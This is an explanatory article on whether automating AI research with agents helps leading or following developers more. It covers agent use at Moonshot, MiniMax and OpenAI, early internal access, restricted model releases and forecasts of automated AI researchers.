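Other Chinese developers have given agents similar jobs. Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie, wrote in September that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had built the system that runs a smaller model for customers on 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The work took two weeks, and the cost per token matched that of common Nvidia chips. Moonshot keeps an agent in its training cluster to watch for failures and do the recovery work that engineers used to get up for in the middle of the night. According to 雷峰网, the agent picks the closest match from 26 recovery plans based on past incidents and rolls the run back automatically.

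The 26 plans are know-how that Moonshot's engineers have written down, and a newcomer that downloaded the same agent wouldn't have them. Agents may therefore preserve some of the advantage of experience while making it less important to have experienced people on duty.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports a similar claim from March 2026, when MiniMax said that its M2.7 model handled 30–50% of its reinforcement-learning team's daily workflow, including tracking experiments and fixing code. In one test, the model improved another model's coding setup over more than 100 rounds and raised its score on the company's internal tests by 30%.

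That doesn't mean MiniMax was ahead of the leaders in automation, because it seems to have counted any part of the workflow that its model handled, not just the work that the model led. By Chan and colleagues' account, Claude led only 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in the same month, compared with 26% in August.

Downloadable models are also becoming good enough to help other developers. Florian Brand, a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, told Lambert that Kimi K3 was usable for supervising training runs and running some experiments. It wrote simpler code than OpenAI's models but missed unusual cases that they caught.

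### Early use and restricted access

Leaders can use a new model for research as soon as it works well enough. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could buy a comparable model. OpenAI's Codex team used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to find bugs in that model's training. If an open-weight equivalent arrives 4 to 7 months after the public release, a follower that relies on downloading models gets it about 7.5 to 10.5 months after the leader's staff got theirs.

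OpenAI's researchers value this early access. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than have a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. They also have the chips to use it heavily. In October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labour per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

Safety rules can reduce a leader's advantage. On August 7, before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities and confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models, which were probably less useful to the company.

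Leaders can also withhold a finished model from some or all customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that this would make it harder for followers to keep up through distillation. Followers also couldn't use the model as a research agent. Brand expects access to the best models to become more and more restricted, while capabilities just behind the frontier become a commodity.

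In the two-developer model, if only the leader had agents, the newcomer would run at 1% of the leader's speed instead of 8%. The experienced follower would stay at 11%, because it is short of chips rather than labour. Restricting agents alone would therefore do more to keep out new competitors than to hold back companies like Moonshot, except to the extent that those companies need agents to get more out of their chips.

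The restrictions can also lead users to switch to open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack on its systems, the safeguards on Claude and GPT blocked the work, according to Brand, so it used a weaker GLM model instead. Researchers who can't use the best agents could do the same, with some loss of quality.

Outsiders may not notice if early use of systems that automate research lets the leaders pull ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that developers use these systems internally first and could automate much of their research without anyone else knowing. Published estimates of the lag would not reflect a widening gap between the agents that leaders use privately and those available to everyone else.

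### Forecasts

Ho expects automated research to favour the leaders because they can run more copies of the best models. In April he described the gains from automation as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, though he thought that would probably change within a few years. The capability gap between leaders and followers could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. He quotes Tang Jie as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

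Tang is nevertheless investing heavily in automation. He has described Z.ai's planned GLM-6.0 as a "fully self-trained" model, and the company intends to put about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising into self-improving systems. He says the hardest problem is getting a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how to evaluate its own training results. Agents at the leading American developers also struggle with these judgements.

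Lambert had expected the gap between closed and open-weight models to grow as training became more expensive, but by July he thought it was shrinking. This favours the followers, but it is weak evidence about the effect of automation, because agents had only just begun to do much of the work. Even at OpenAI, agents' total working time did not exceed the human researchers' until June 2026.

The next two years should provide better evidence on whether automation helps leaders or followers more. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that such a system was "a few years away". Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI will be able to complete months-long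 research projects by mid-2028.

If OpenAI met its target and the delays stayed as they are now, followers could download an equivalent around the end of 2028. How much they lost by waiting would depend on how fast the leader moved in the meantime. Using estimates of how much AI progress extra research effort has produced in the past, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, a follower four months behind would lack progress that now takes more than three years.

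That calculation assumes no other bottleneck emerges, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, a chip shortage could prevent this acceleration. Final training runs of three months or more could also slow it, although developers may be able to keep improving an existing model instead of starting again. Both limits would slow the leader however good its agents were, and give followers more time to obtain similar agents.
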